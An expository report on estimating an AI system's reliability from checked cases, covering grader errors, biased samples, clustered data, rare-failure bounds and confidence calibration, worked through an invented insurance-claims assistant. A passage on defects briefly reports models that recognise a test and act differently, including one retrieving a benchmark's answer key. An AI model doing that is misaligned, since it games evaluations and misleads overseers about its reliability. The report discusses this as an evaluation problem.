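# Validating an AI system's reliability when the validation data are unreliable

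## What is validated, and what can be wrong with the data

Validating an AI system means estimating, from a limited number of checked cases, how often the system is wrong and whether its stated confidence is justified. Evaluators compare a few hundred or a few thousand of the system's answers with an answer key, then use the percentage that are wrong to estimate the error rate on answers nobody will check. This estimate can be wrong, with no sign of it in the percentage itself, if the answer key contains mistakes, the checked cases are unlike those that arise in practice, or the system has already been exposed to the test cases.

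In an invented example, an insurer's claims staff ask an AI assistant what policies cover. Some questions are routine, such as whether a standard policy pays for a broken window. Others are difficult because policies overlap or the facts are disputed. An auditor takes 1,000 answers from the log and uses a language model as an automated grader to mark each one right or wrong.

| Kind of question | Answers audited | Marked wrong | Share marked wrong | Share of actual use |
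|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 40 | 5% | 50% |
| Difficult | 200 | 60 | 30% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

The audit reports an error rate of 10%, but it does not include the figures in the last column. Difficult questions make up a fifth of the audited answers but half of the office's real work.

### From checked cases to unchecked ones

An *output* is one answer or completed task that the system produces. A *grader* is whatever marks an output right or wrong, which may be an answer key, a test program, a person or, as in the claims office, another model. The *target population* is the stated set of cases for which the auditor wants to know the system's reliability, usually the cases it handles in use. For the claims office, it is every question the staff put to the assistant. The *error rate* is the share of outputs in this population that are actually wrong, whether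 or not the grader marks them wrong, and accuracy is one minus this share. The auditor estimates the error rate from the grader's marks.

The audit records that the grader marked 100 of these 1,000 answers wrong. The claim that one answer in ten is wrong in the office's daily work is an inference from that record, and it could be false even if the count is correct. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws a similar distinction for benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. It separates accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and observes that evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. The wider claim is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a selection from that universe. Two models can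 therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider measure.

Inferring a system's reliability on unchecked questions from its results on checked ones requires assumptions, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls generalization conditions. In the simplest case, the assumption is that the checked questions are a random draw from the same source as the unchecked ones. Most practical conclusions need more than that. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that evaluators go on to read the result as evidence of a capability, extend it to new tasks, apply it to another site, and add assumptions about the people who will review the outputs. Each extension needs its own evidence. In Reynolds's legal-research case, a benchmark result and a deployment study can each be sound and still fail to support each other, because nothing connects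 what the benchmark measured to what the study measured. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, advises asking what claim a score supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions.

The claim should also be about the *system*, which is the AI model with its prompts, tools and settings, rather than the model alone. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules, show how much the rest of the system can matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official test software. It scored 38.3% once the testers let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI has an interest in the higher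 figure, but the test's own maintainers have since found a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model's best score was 62.7% with a minimal interface common to all providers and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Each figure measures the model in one configuration, so neither is the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra in general.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies to AI a rule that engineers use when certifying machines. A reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. After any change to a prompt, a tool or the model, the affected parts need retesting. If the claims office rewrites the assistant's instructions, the 10% figure describes only the assistant as it was before the change.

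### Three questions about reliability

A person who asks whether the assistant is reliable may want to know how often it errs, whether its stated confidence is believable, or whether the answer it just gave is right. People confuse these questions, and evidence that helps answer one can be almost no help with the others.

*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a calibrated system gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are right. If the grader's marks are all correct and the claims assistant attaches 90% confidence to every answer, the assistant is perfectly calibrated over the audited answers, because 90% of them are right. If it attached 99% to every answer instead, its error rate would be the same but its confidence would be much too high. A good error rate therefore does not show that a system is well calibrated. *Assessing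 and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) makes this point, drawing on earlier work on language models.

The assistant that always reports 90% confidence is also miscalibrated on each kind of question. In the audit, it is right on 95% of the routine questions and 70% of the difficult ones, so it is underconfident on the first and far too confident on the second. These errors cancel only in a sample with four routine questions for every difficult one. Calibration therefore depends on the set of cases as well as the system. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) argues more generally that calibration cannot be treated as a property internal to the model, and that a claim of calibration has to name the class of checks and the conditions for which it holds.

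A system's overall accuracy does not show whether a particular answer is right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable configurations of prompt and output format. Measured against labels from human coders, the configurations had similar accuracies, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. An official who has one of those labels may know the system's accuracy to within a couple of points but not whether a slightly different prompt would have produced another topic. Similarly, the 10% in the claims office is a proportion of wrong answers and does not identify which answers are wrong.

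### Two meanings of calibration

In the laboratory, where the word has an older use, calibrating an instrument means testing it on things whose values are already established. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, describes two steps, which are to establish how the instrument's readings relate to the values of known standards and then to use that relation to turn a new reading into a measurement result. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, the chemist Lavinda (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that evaluate scientific work, as one would to a melting-point apparatus. One shows the evaluator a case verified as sound and a copy with one fact altered, and checks whether it objects only to the altered one. Lavinda notes that this is not probability calibration, which would require confidence estimates to compare with the outcomes.

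The literature on AI evaluation uses "calibration" in both senses, sometimes within one paper. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the "calibration dataset" consists of cases that both humans and an automated grader have marked, which is the laboratory sense. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses "calibration items" to test its graders and also defines calibration as agreement between probabilities and frequencies.

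From here on, *calibration* on its own means the match between confidence and frequency, not the checking of a grader against known cases. Those known cases form a *gold sample*, a smaller set of cases whose labels come from the most trustworthy procedure available. In the claims office, senior adjusters might create one by marking a portion of the 1,000 answers again by hand with the policy documents open. *Calibration data* is the broader term for any checked cases used to estimate the error rate, the system's calibration or the grader's mistakes.

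### Random error and bias

If the auditor had drawn a different 800 routine and 200 difficult answers, the grader might have marked 92 wrong, or 109. This is random error, which the JCGM defines as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. It is generally assumed to average zero, so it shrinks as cases accumulate. With a hundred times as many answers, the scatter in the reported rate falls to about a tenth. A confidence interval, the range usually printed beside a score, normally covers only this scatter.

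Systematic error "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when a measurement is repeated, as the JCGM puts it, so a larger sample does not remove it. The JCGM reserves the term "bias" for an estimate of a systematic error, but this report follows statisticians in using it for the error itself. If the auditor sampled 100,000 answers, still with four routine ones for each difficult one, the estimated failure rate would settle more firmly around 10%. That estimate would be too low, because half of the office's work is difficult and the assistant fails on difficult questions six times as often as on routine ones.

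The best-known demonstration is *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccination. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the paper's chart, but by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The researchers calculated that in April it was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people would have been. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a register of addresses, stayed close to the official count, and its 95% confidence intervals contained that figure in 10 of 11 waves.

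The paper uses an exact formula for the error of a sample mean:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having a high value. Under random selection, ρ differs from zero only by chance and stays close to it. Skewed selection moves ρ further from zero, and the formula multiplies it by a factor that depends on the fraction of the population sampled rather than the number of responses, and even a quarter of a million responses is a tiny fraction of a country's population.

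Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with AI outputs. They took a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true average satisfaction was known, and drew samples that included responses the user had rejected at about twice the rate of the others. With 5% of the responses in the sample, ρ was only 0.029 in size, but by the formula that still shifts the average by about an eighth of a standard deviation (0.029 × √19 ≈ 0.13). Larger samples did not reduce the bias. If rejected responses keep entering at double the rate, ρ rises as the sample grows and offsets the gain from the extra cases, so the intervals narrow around the same wrong value. They created this skew deliberately, but in deployed systems the cases that reach a human grader are often those that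 drew a complaint or an automatic flag. Kawano and colleagues stress that no one can verify assumptions about such a selection process from the selected cases alone.

### Five defects that more data do not cure

Bias can enter an audit at several points, and the biases can have opposite effects. In the claims office, an overly strict grader makes the assistant look worse than it is, while the surplus of routine questions makes it look better. These effects could even cancel out, making the reported 10% correct by accident.

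The answer key may be wrong. If someone compiled it from last year's policy terms, the grader will mark some correct answers wrong. Adding questions does not reduce the share of incorrect marks, because the key will be wrong for the same proportion of the new ones.

Even with a perfect key, the grader can still misjudge an answer, for instance because the assistant phrased a correct ruling in an unexpected way. Some of the 100 answers marked wrong are then right, and some of the other 900 are wrong. A grader's sensitivity is how often it recognises right answers, and its specificity is how often it recognises wrong ones. Because of such errors, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against treating an automated grader's raw scores as unbiased estimates of accuracy. A larger sample does not remove the bias, because a grader that misreads one correct answer in twenty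 will keep doing so at the same rate however many answers it grades.

Some questions have no trusted label, because experienced adjusters disagree and no higher authority can settle the matter. Agreement on a label does not establish that it is correct. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders gave a different one. When Yorke kept only the questions on which the eight agreed, the baseline configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. Adding unlabelled cases provides more instances of agreement, but no correct labels to check them against.

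The defect in the table above is an unrepresentative sample, since the proportions in the audit differ from those in the office. A larger sample drawn the same way would match the wrong proportions more closely.

Finally, the test questions may have been in the system's training data, or the system may recognise that it is being tested and act differently than it does in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that recognises a benchmark and retrieves the answer key, so that its score partly measures skill at searching the web. NIST keeps the data in its new testing programme out of developers' reach partly because it fears that questions will leak, according to PYMNTS's July 2026 report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Adding more questions that the system has already seen or recognises as a test only measures more precisely how it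 performs on such questions.

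## Estimating the error rate from a sound sample

Suppose the claims office's data had none of the defects shown in the audit table. The grader marked every answer correctly, and the 1,000 answers were a random sample of the answers to all the staff's questions. If 100 were still wrong, 10% would be a fair estimate of the error rate, and the auditor would only have to work out how far chance could have moved it from the true rate. That calculation is easier to get wrong than it looks, mainly because answers that seem to be independent evidence often are not.

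### From a count to an interval

The auditor starts by defining the target population precisely enough for a colleague to draw a sample from it, for example every answer the assistant gave to claims staff in June in its current configuration. This also fixes the denominator of the error rate. An office that kept only a file of complaints would know about some errors but not how many answers the assistant gave in total. Pan and colleagues see the same gap in AI incident records, which rarely state the exposure (miles driven, hours of work, calls to tools), so their counts usually can't be turned into rates.

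Next, a random number generator picks answers from the complete log, giving each the same chance of selection. Unequal chances also work if the auditor knows them and weights the answers accordingly. Graders then count errors against a written definition. The definition should settle borderline cases in advance, such as a right ruling that cites the wrong clause, because graders who decide them as they go may push the count towards the total they expect.

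The last step is the interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 audits of the same kind. The textbook version uses the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of errors and n the number of answers. Here it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives 8.1% to 11.9%. The Wilson interval instead collects every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its limits are

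[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which gives 8.3% to 12.0%.

The choice of confidence interval hardly matters with 1,000 answers, but it can matter a great deal in a small sample. If an auditor checks 30 answers and finds one wrong, the textbook interval runs from −3.1% to 9.8%, which includes impossible negative error rates. The Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 16.7%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook interval for language model tests because the central limit theorem makes averages of many independent scores approximately normal. *Position* (2025) argues, however, that evaluators rarely have many independent scores, since benchmarks are becoming smaller and more specialised and their questions are often related. It also reports that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data to imitate repeated audits, performed poorly, while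 better-suited classical and Bayesian intervals were much more reliable. Miller's argument also depends on a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their advice suggests.

A precise estimate requires a large sample, because the confidence interval narrows only with the square root of the sample size. To estimate an error rate near 10% to within one percentage point either way, the office would have to check a sample of about 3,500.

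### Ten questions about the same policy

Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 100 policy documents, with ten questions about each. If the assistant misreads an exclusion in one policy, that single mistake may cause it to get four or five of the ten questions wrong. Statisticians call such data clustered and measure the dependence by the correlation r between answers in the same cluster, which is 0 if knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't help predict the other nine, and 1 if all ten are right or wrong together.

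With clusters of equal size m, the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision, is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 357. The half-width of the interval rises from 1.9 to about 3.1 points, and the Wilson interval becomes 7.3% to 13.5%. An auditor who ignored the correlation within documents would still estimate the error rate at 10%, but with a margin of error that is much too small.

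More questions about the same documents would barely help. A hundred questions on each of the 100 documents would make 10,000 answers with an effective sample size of only 481, and further questions could never raise it above 500. One question on each of 1,000 documents would give an effective sample size of 1,000. An auditor with a fixed budget for checking should therefore spread it over as many documents as possible, even though opening a new document takes longer than asking another question about the last one.

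Miller's clustered standard error accounts for the correlation using the scores themselves, so an evaluator does not have to guess it. The calculation starts from the ordinary standard error and, for every pair of answers in the same cluster, adds the product of their deviations from the average score. When answers in a cluster tend to be wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

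Miller calculated the effect of clustering for Anthropic models on three published tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 groups of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one, so the test was as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was 10% larger than the naive one. On MGSM, which puts each of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. By the formula above, a ratio of 1.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.2 assumed for the claims office is not extreme. Miller concludes that the intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow for the reading tests.

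### These questions, or questions like these

The margin of error also depends on which accuracy the evaluator is estimating. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*.

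Two sources of chance affect a score. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one occasion and wrongly on the next, which makes both kinds of accuracy uncertain. The selection of questions affects only generalized accuracy. If the evaluator puts each of n questions to the system K times and averages the results, Miller's formula for the variance of the score is

(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between questions, which comes from some being harder than others, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out.

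Two imaginary versions of the claims assistant, both with a 10% error rate, show how much this can matter. The steady version always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, while the erratic version has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any question.

| Version, with 1,000 questions | Margin for these questions | Margin for questions like these |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, one run | none | ±1.9 points |
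| Steady, ten runs | none | ±1.9 points |
| Erratic, one run | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Erratic, ten runs | ±0.6 points | ±0.6 points |

A single run cannot distinguish the two versions, since either is likely to produce about 100 errors in 1,000. The textbook interval is ±1.9 points for both. That is right for generalized accuracy but far too wide for the steady version's benchmark accuracy, because another run would give exactly the same result. NIST shows this pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the simple average gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a method that separates the two sources of chance.

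The claims office wants generalized accuracy because the staff will not ask the assistant June's questions again. Benchmark accuracy would be the right quantity if, for example, a regulator required correct answers to a fixed list of questions.

Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In these statistical models, the probability of a correct answer depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but their intervals were narrower. The extra precision comes from added assumptions about how difficulty varies, and NIST claims it only when the statistical model is well specified. An auditor who cannot check those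 assumptions is safer with the wider interval around the simple average.

The mixed models also showed how the two sources of chance combine. A set of the tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables of data and judging whether arguments are logically valid. They answered repeated questions more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question. GPQA-Diamond's question writers had labelled each question by difficulty, but these labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the 22 language models, which raised a doubt about the benchmarks themselves. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

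### Running the same task again

Extra runs are often cheaper than extra questions, but in Miller's formula they reduce only W, so their benefit soon levels off. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes W twice B. Running each question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, four times by a half, and six times by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

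An evaluator who runs a model several times on each question should average the runs for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. Five runs on 1,000 questions produce 5,000 results, but these form 1,000 clusters of five and should not be treated as 5,000 separate cases. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

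Miller also advises against removing the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At a lower temperature, a model that would be right 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another may always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs then agree, but scores differ more between questions, and the average may change too. The result applies to the office's assistant only if the office also plans to run it at the lower setting.

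Variation between runs can be worth measuring in its own right, because it affects what the office can do about errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an AI agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. If the assistant consistently failed on certain topics, the office could send those to a senior adjuster, but it could not do this if the errors might occur on any topic.

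*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this difference called outcome consistency. An evaluator runs each task several times, finds the share of successes p̂, calculates (2p̂ − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the system succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A system that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so consistency has to be read alongside accuracy.

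The expression equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), and p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance between runs of the same task, so outcome consistency is a rescaled version of W. The steady assistant would score 1, and the erratic one would score 0.64 over many runs. With few runs, the measure overestimates consistency because runs can agree by chance. An agent that succeeded on every task with probability one half should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs per task.

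Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so that the remaining variation came from other causes, such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the provider's servers. Outcome consistency was still low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

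They combined consistency with measures of robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved only a little overall, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and 26 tasks are a small sample however many times an evaluator repeats them. An earlier preprint stated the outcome-consistency calculation incorrectly, so anyone reusing the measure should take it from the conference version.

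### When no failure appears

Some errors are so serious that the office cares about them even if they are very rare. Suppose the auditor looks for answers that confirm cover for a loss the policy plainly excludes, and finds none in 1,000. The textbook formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that such errors never happen. A better method is to find the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 answers is (1 − p)^1,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. In general, when a sample of n answers contains no failures, the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

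This limit assumes that the grader would have recognised a failure. If it catches only 60% of them, as a gold sample might reveal, the clean result shows only that detectable failures are rarer than 0.3%. The limit for all failures is 0.3% divided by 0.6, or 0.5%. The same division sets the sample sizes needed to support stronger claims:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free cases, perfect grader | Failure-free cases, grader catches 60% |
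|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |

These figures also assume that the cases are independent draws from the target population. If each policy had ten questions that were always answered all correctly or all incorrectly, 1,000 correct answers would count as only 100 independent cases, and the limit would be 3%. The figures also assume that the test finds no failures. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 needs about 474,000 cases, even with a perfect grader.

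Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark was the American rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, to estimate that rate to within 20%. The formula assumes that each mile is an independent trial with the same chance of a fatal crash. The test roads and weather must therefore resemble those of ordinary driving, and the cars' software must stay the same throughout the test, though no developer would leave it unchanged for 12 years.

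### What earlier confidence can add

Two decades earlier, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had considered aircraft software that was supposed to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial degree of belief as evidence arrives. They showed that if the observer starts with no useful knowledge, a period of operation without failure gives even odds of surviving another period of the same length. Similarly, 1,000 clean answers from the claims assistant would give about even odds that the next 1,000 were also clean. To justify a median time to failure of a billion hours, this observer would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

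The calculation assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant rate and that the test cases are statistically representative of operational use. It can also include knowledge from outside the test, such as experience with similar products. In one example, however, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

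*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later message to a mailing list on system safety, makes a similar point against Kalra and Paddock. Every car developer takes precautions that give some confidence before the car reaches the road, so the message asks instead how much the driving adds to that confidence. This framing is fairer, but the message acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence beforehand. For an AI system, the developer's earlier confidence would itself need evidence.

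Adding a second model to check the assistant may not avoid the need for the long test, because their failure rates can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If each misses a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, independence would mean that both miss it only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini reported experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that causes one program to fail is likely to be hard for the others. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same underlying model also tended to fail together.

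Very long simulated tests have since become feasible because computing is cheap, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what a test can support depends on the system and the available evidence. As the number of cases stops being the constraint, other doubts become more important, such as whether the procedure for deciding what counts as a failure is trustworthy. The claims office could generate 300,000 questions in a day, but a grader that wrongly flagged one sound answer in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms. Any kind of failure that the grader never recognised would also go undetected, however large the test.

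### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failures occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extract more information from each case by measuring how close it came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A question with a 1 in 1,000 chance probably wouldn't produce the behaviour if asked once, but asking 10,000 such questions would almost certainly produce it at least once.

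To forecast the worst cases, the researchers measure this probability p for each test query, by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and for each of the ten highest scores, they find the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of this share falls in an approximately straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten points and extend it. With a test of 1,000 queries, they can measure p for the top 1% and the top 0.1%, then use the line to predict the value of p that only one query in 100,000 would reach.

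Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, among other behaviours. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but they are much looser than an ordinary confidence interval. When the researchers forecast the risk from the worst single query, 72% of forecasts across all the sizes they tried were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

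The method needs fewer queries, but measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many answers per query (100 to 500 in the researchers' trial), and all of them have to be graded. The forecast also rests on only ten observations, so a different draw of test queries can change it considerably, and the straight line may not continue beyond the range of the test. The researchers checked this for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but widely used models answer billions of queries a day.

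The method of Jones and colleagues also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They studied a change in the number of queries, not in the kind. In their misuse trials, a language model wrote the queries without adapting them to earlier responses. A claimant who learns which wording gets the assistant to confirm cover, and shares it with others, would break the same-distribution assumption.

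## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

If the assistant stated its confidence in each answer, and that confidence matched its accuracy, the claims staff could act on the confident answers and pass the doubtful ones to a senior adjuster. An auditor can test whether the two match on the same 1,000 answers, still assuming that they are a random sample and that the grader marked them all correctly. The result will be less precise than the estimate of the overall error rate, because the auditor has to estimate the accuracy at each level of confidence using only the answers at that level.

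### Where a confidence comes from

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities can serve as a measure of the model's confidence. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) told models to reply with a letter only, took the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the largest as the model's confidence. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 16% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, wrong, but its average confidence was 96%, and its confidence was above 99% on 77% of the questions.

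The method works less well for the claims office. The assistant can word the same ruling in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the ruling is right. Many commercial providers also withhold token probabilities.

Evaluators can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer and explained that 25 meant a random guess among four options. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often people are right when they express it. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that language models get no explicit training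 in stating their confidence, and proposes a training method that rewards the number closest to the true chance of being right.

Whether stated confidences are better calibrated than token probabilities seems to depend on the model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared the two in models tuned on human feedback. Claude 2's stated confidences were consistently better calibrated than its token probabilities, but Claude 1 was worse at stating a confidence than the OpenAI models tested. These models are long out of date, but an evaluator still has to test whichever kind of confidence they choose on the system they are evaluating.

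A third option is to ask the same question several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence level. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one. If the steady version of the claims assistant repeats the same wrong rulings every time, this method assigns 100% confidence to every answer, including the 10% that are wrong.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

However the confidence levels were obtained, the auditor groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the claims assistant states only three confidence levels, 99%, 90% and 60%.

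| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 470 | 94% | +5 points | 0.059 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 0 points | 0.090 |
| 60% | 200 | 160 | 80% | −20 points | 0.200 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | −1.5 points | 0.096 |

On average the assistant looks slightly underconfident, by 1.5 points, but only because overconfidence at the top partly offsets underconfidence at the bottom. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents this by ignoring the direction of each difference:

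ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. For the assistant, ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 6.5 points. Most systems state many different confidence levels, so the auditor has to choose how to group them. Common choices are ten ranges of equal width and ten groups with equal numbers of answers.

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can be calculated without grouping the answers. A right answer at 99% confidence adds almost nothing to the total, while a wrong one adds about 0.98. Lower scores are better, and the assistant's is 0.096.

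If an answer has a true chance a of being right and the system states c, the expected squared error is

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is zero only when c equals a, so a system gets its best expected score by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated confidence is exactly right. In the table, miscalibration accounts for about 0.009 of the Brier score and this remaining uncertainty for 0.087, so a Brier score is far from a pure measure of calibration.

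### Calibrated but useless for sorting

An assistant that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.090, slightly better than the 0.096 in the table. But it would be less useful to the staff, because they couldn't use its stated confidence to choose which answers to check. If the senior adjusters have time to review 200 answers, they can review the table's 200 answers at 60% confidence and find 40 of the 100 errors. If the assistant always stated 90%, they would have to pick 200 answers at random and would find about 20 errors.

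*Discrimination* is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A perfect sorter scores 1, the constant assistant scores 0.5, and the assistant in the table scores 0.64.

The auditor could repair the table's miscalibration by reading "99%" as 94% and "60%" as 80%. On these data, ECE then falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.087, which beats the constant assistant. AUROC stays at 0.64 because the answers are still in the same order. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that AUROC stays the same under every adjustment that preserves the order of the confidences. An assistant whose confidences separate right answers from wrong ones well can therefore be well or badly calibrated. The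 paper also finds that an adjustment fitted on one kind of task may fail on another.

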